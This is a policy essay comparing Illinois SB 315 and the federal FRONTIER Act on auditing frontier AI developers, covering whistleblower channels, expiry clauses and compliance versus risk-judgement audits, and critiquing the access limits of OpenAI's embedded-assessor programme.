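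Sceptics tend to care more about insiders than about the public, since a company's own testers usually know which safeguards don't work. Illinois's SB 315 protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report dangers to the state. It also makes large developers set up an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to whoever used it. The advocacy group ARI, in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, criticised the federal FRONTIER Act for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. A sceptic would probably prefer SB 315 on this ground alone, even though the FRONTIER Act requires more of the auditor.

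The three views all differ on repeal. An earlier federal draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have ended its duties on frontier developers after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Illinois's law has no expiry date, but a state agency must report every year and recommend any changes to it.

An expiry date requires the law's supporters to show that it should be renewed, which is what a sceptic wants. But if six developers were audited annually, three years would produce only 18 audits. That is enough to show whether auditors detect planted flaws and whether companies repair them, but too few to show anything about catastrophes. A legislature that demanded proof of fewer catastrophes would therefore let every audit law expire, including the good ones. On the instrumental view, the legislature should decide in advance what kind of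 evidence would justify renewal. On the procedural view, an expiry date is misguided, because a company's duty to explain itself doesn't end after three years if its models are still dangerous.

Expiry is also riskier if the federal law overrides state laws. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" in objecting to a proposal to override state laws for three years.

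### Passing an audit under a weak framework

A supporter of SB 315, quoted by the Illinois Senate Democrats, said the bill "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". The audit verifies the disclosure but doesn't establish that the disclosed plan is any good, because Illinois lists the topics a framework must cover and lets the developer decide what to promise on each.

Suppose one developer promises 40 specific tests and safeguards, and a rival makes only five promises, mostly vague ones such as applying "proportionate mitigations". If each promise has an independent 2% chance of being broken in a given year, the first developer has a 55% chance of breaking at least one, and the rival about 10%. The more careful company is much more likely to have a violation in its published report, for which it can be fined. The law reduces this disadvantage a little, since the auditor has to say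 whether the company has "substantially" complied and list only material deviations. Still, a developer's lawyers would probably advise promising less.

A developer that expects to fail an audit can also rewrite its framework beforehand. Illinois then requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes the company more answerable, because it has to give a public reason for lowering its standards. The requirement prevents harm only if someone reads that reason and objects effectively.

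There is a respectable argument for checking only compliance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test it had promised without resolving either problem. Such an audit also catches a company that lies about its precautions. So on the instrumental view, a compliance audit can be worth having, provided nobody mistakes it for a finding that the model is safe. A sceptic would reply that people will make this mistake, because "passed its independent safety audit" sounds like a statement about the model.

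On the procedural view, a company's judgements about acceptable risk most need outside scrutiny. Its framework consists largely of such judgements, but a compliance audit like the one in Illinois takes them as given.

The FRONTIER Act would have the verifier judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion that might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe would pass if the chance of the catastrophe were below 5%. But nobody can measure that chance, and two competent verifiers could easily put it at 1% and 10%, so a developer would have good reason to look for one who gives the lower estimate.

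Even with an accurate estimate, the standard allows a 4% chance of disaster for people who may receive none of the benefits. Under the instrumental view, that can be acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total harms, although many who hold this view would give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Under the procedural view, a private firm hired by the developer can't be the one to decide. The bill partly meets this objection by having the department set minimum requirements after public comment. If those requirements set a limit on risk, the verifier would only have to estimate the risk.

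### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first "embedded assessors". They will see some internal models and training processes, and can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information. No law requires this, so OpenAI could set the terms.

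Critics think the terms fall well short of the promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read internal staff messages about their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, and that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

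Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the breach, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers. According to Wiblin, the company said there had been a breach of trust but did not say what it was. Korbak knows better than most what access outside investigators need, though he may have a grievance.

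OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list and ask the company for a statement about anything they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

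Some of this is fair. Internal messages contain personal conversations and commercial secrets that have nothing to do with safety, and other developers have kept control over disclosure too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company approved which of its non-public information METR could publish. The limits on staff contact are harder to defend. In an earlier post, OpenAI said outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation". But assessors who interview mainly people the company has picked will tend to hear what the company already believes. An employee who thinks a safeguard is failing may also say nothing if the assessor has to tell OpenAI first.

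On the instrumental view, the programme is probably still better than nothing, since assessors who can examine internal models and training may find faults that outsiders would miss. It would be less useful if it led OpenAI to cut its own checks. The programme does much less to make OpenAI answerable, because OpenAI chose the assessors, approves the members of some of their teams and edits what they publish. That makes them closer to consultants than to representatives of the public. A sceptic would worry most about the word "embedded", which suggests to outsiders that the assessors can examine whatever they like.

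The Illinois law wouldn't clearly change these terms, because it entitles an auditor to materials but doesn't mention interviews. The FRONTIER Act would give a verifier timely access to personnel, systems and records, and the only limits it would allow on that access are security restrictions narrowly tailored to protect secrets. The verifier would also have to describe in its report any material limit on what it could examine. OpenAI's assessors could follow that reporting rule now by publishing a list of the people and records they asked for and did not get.
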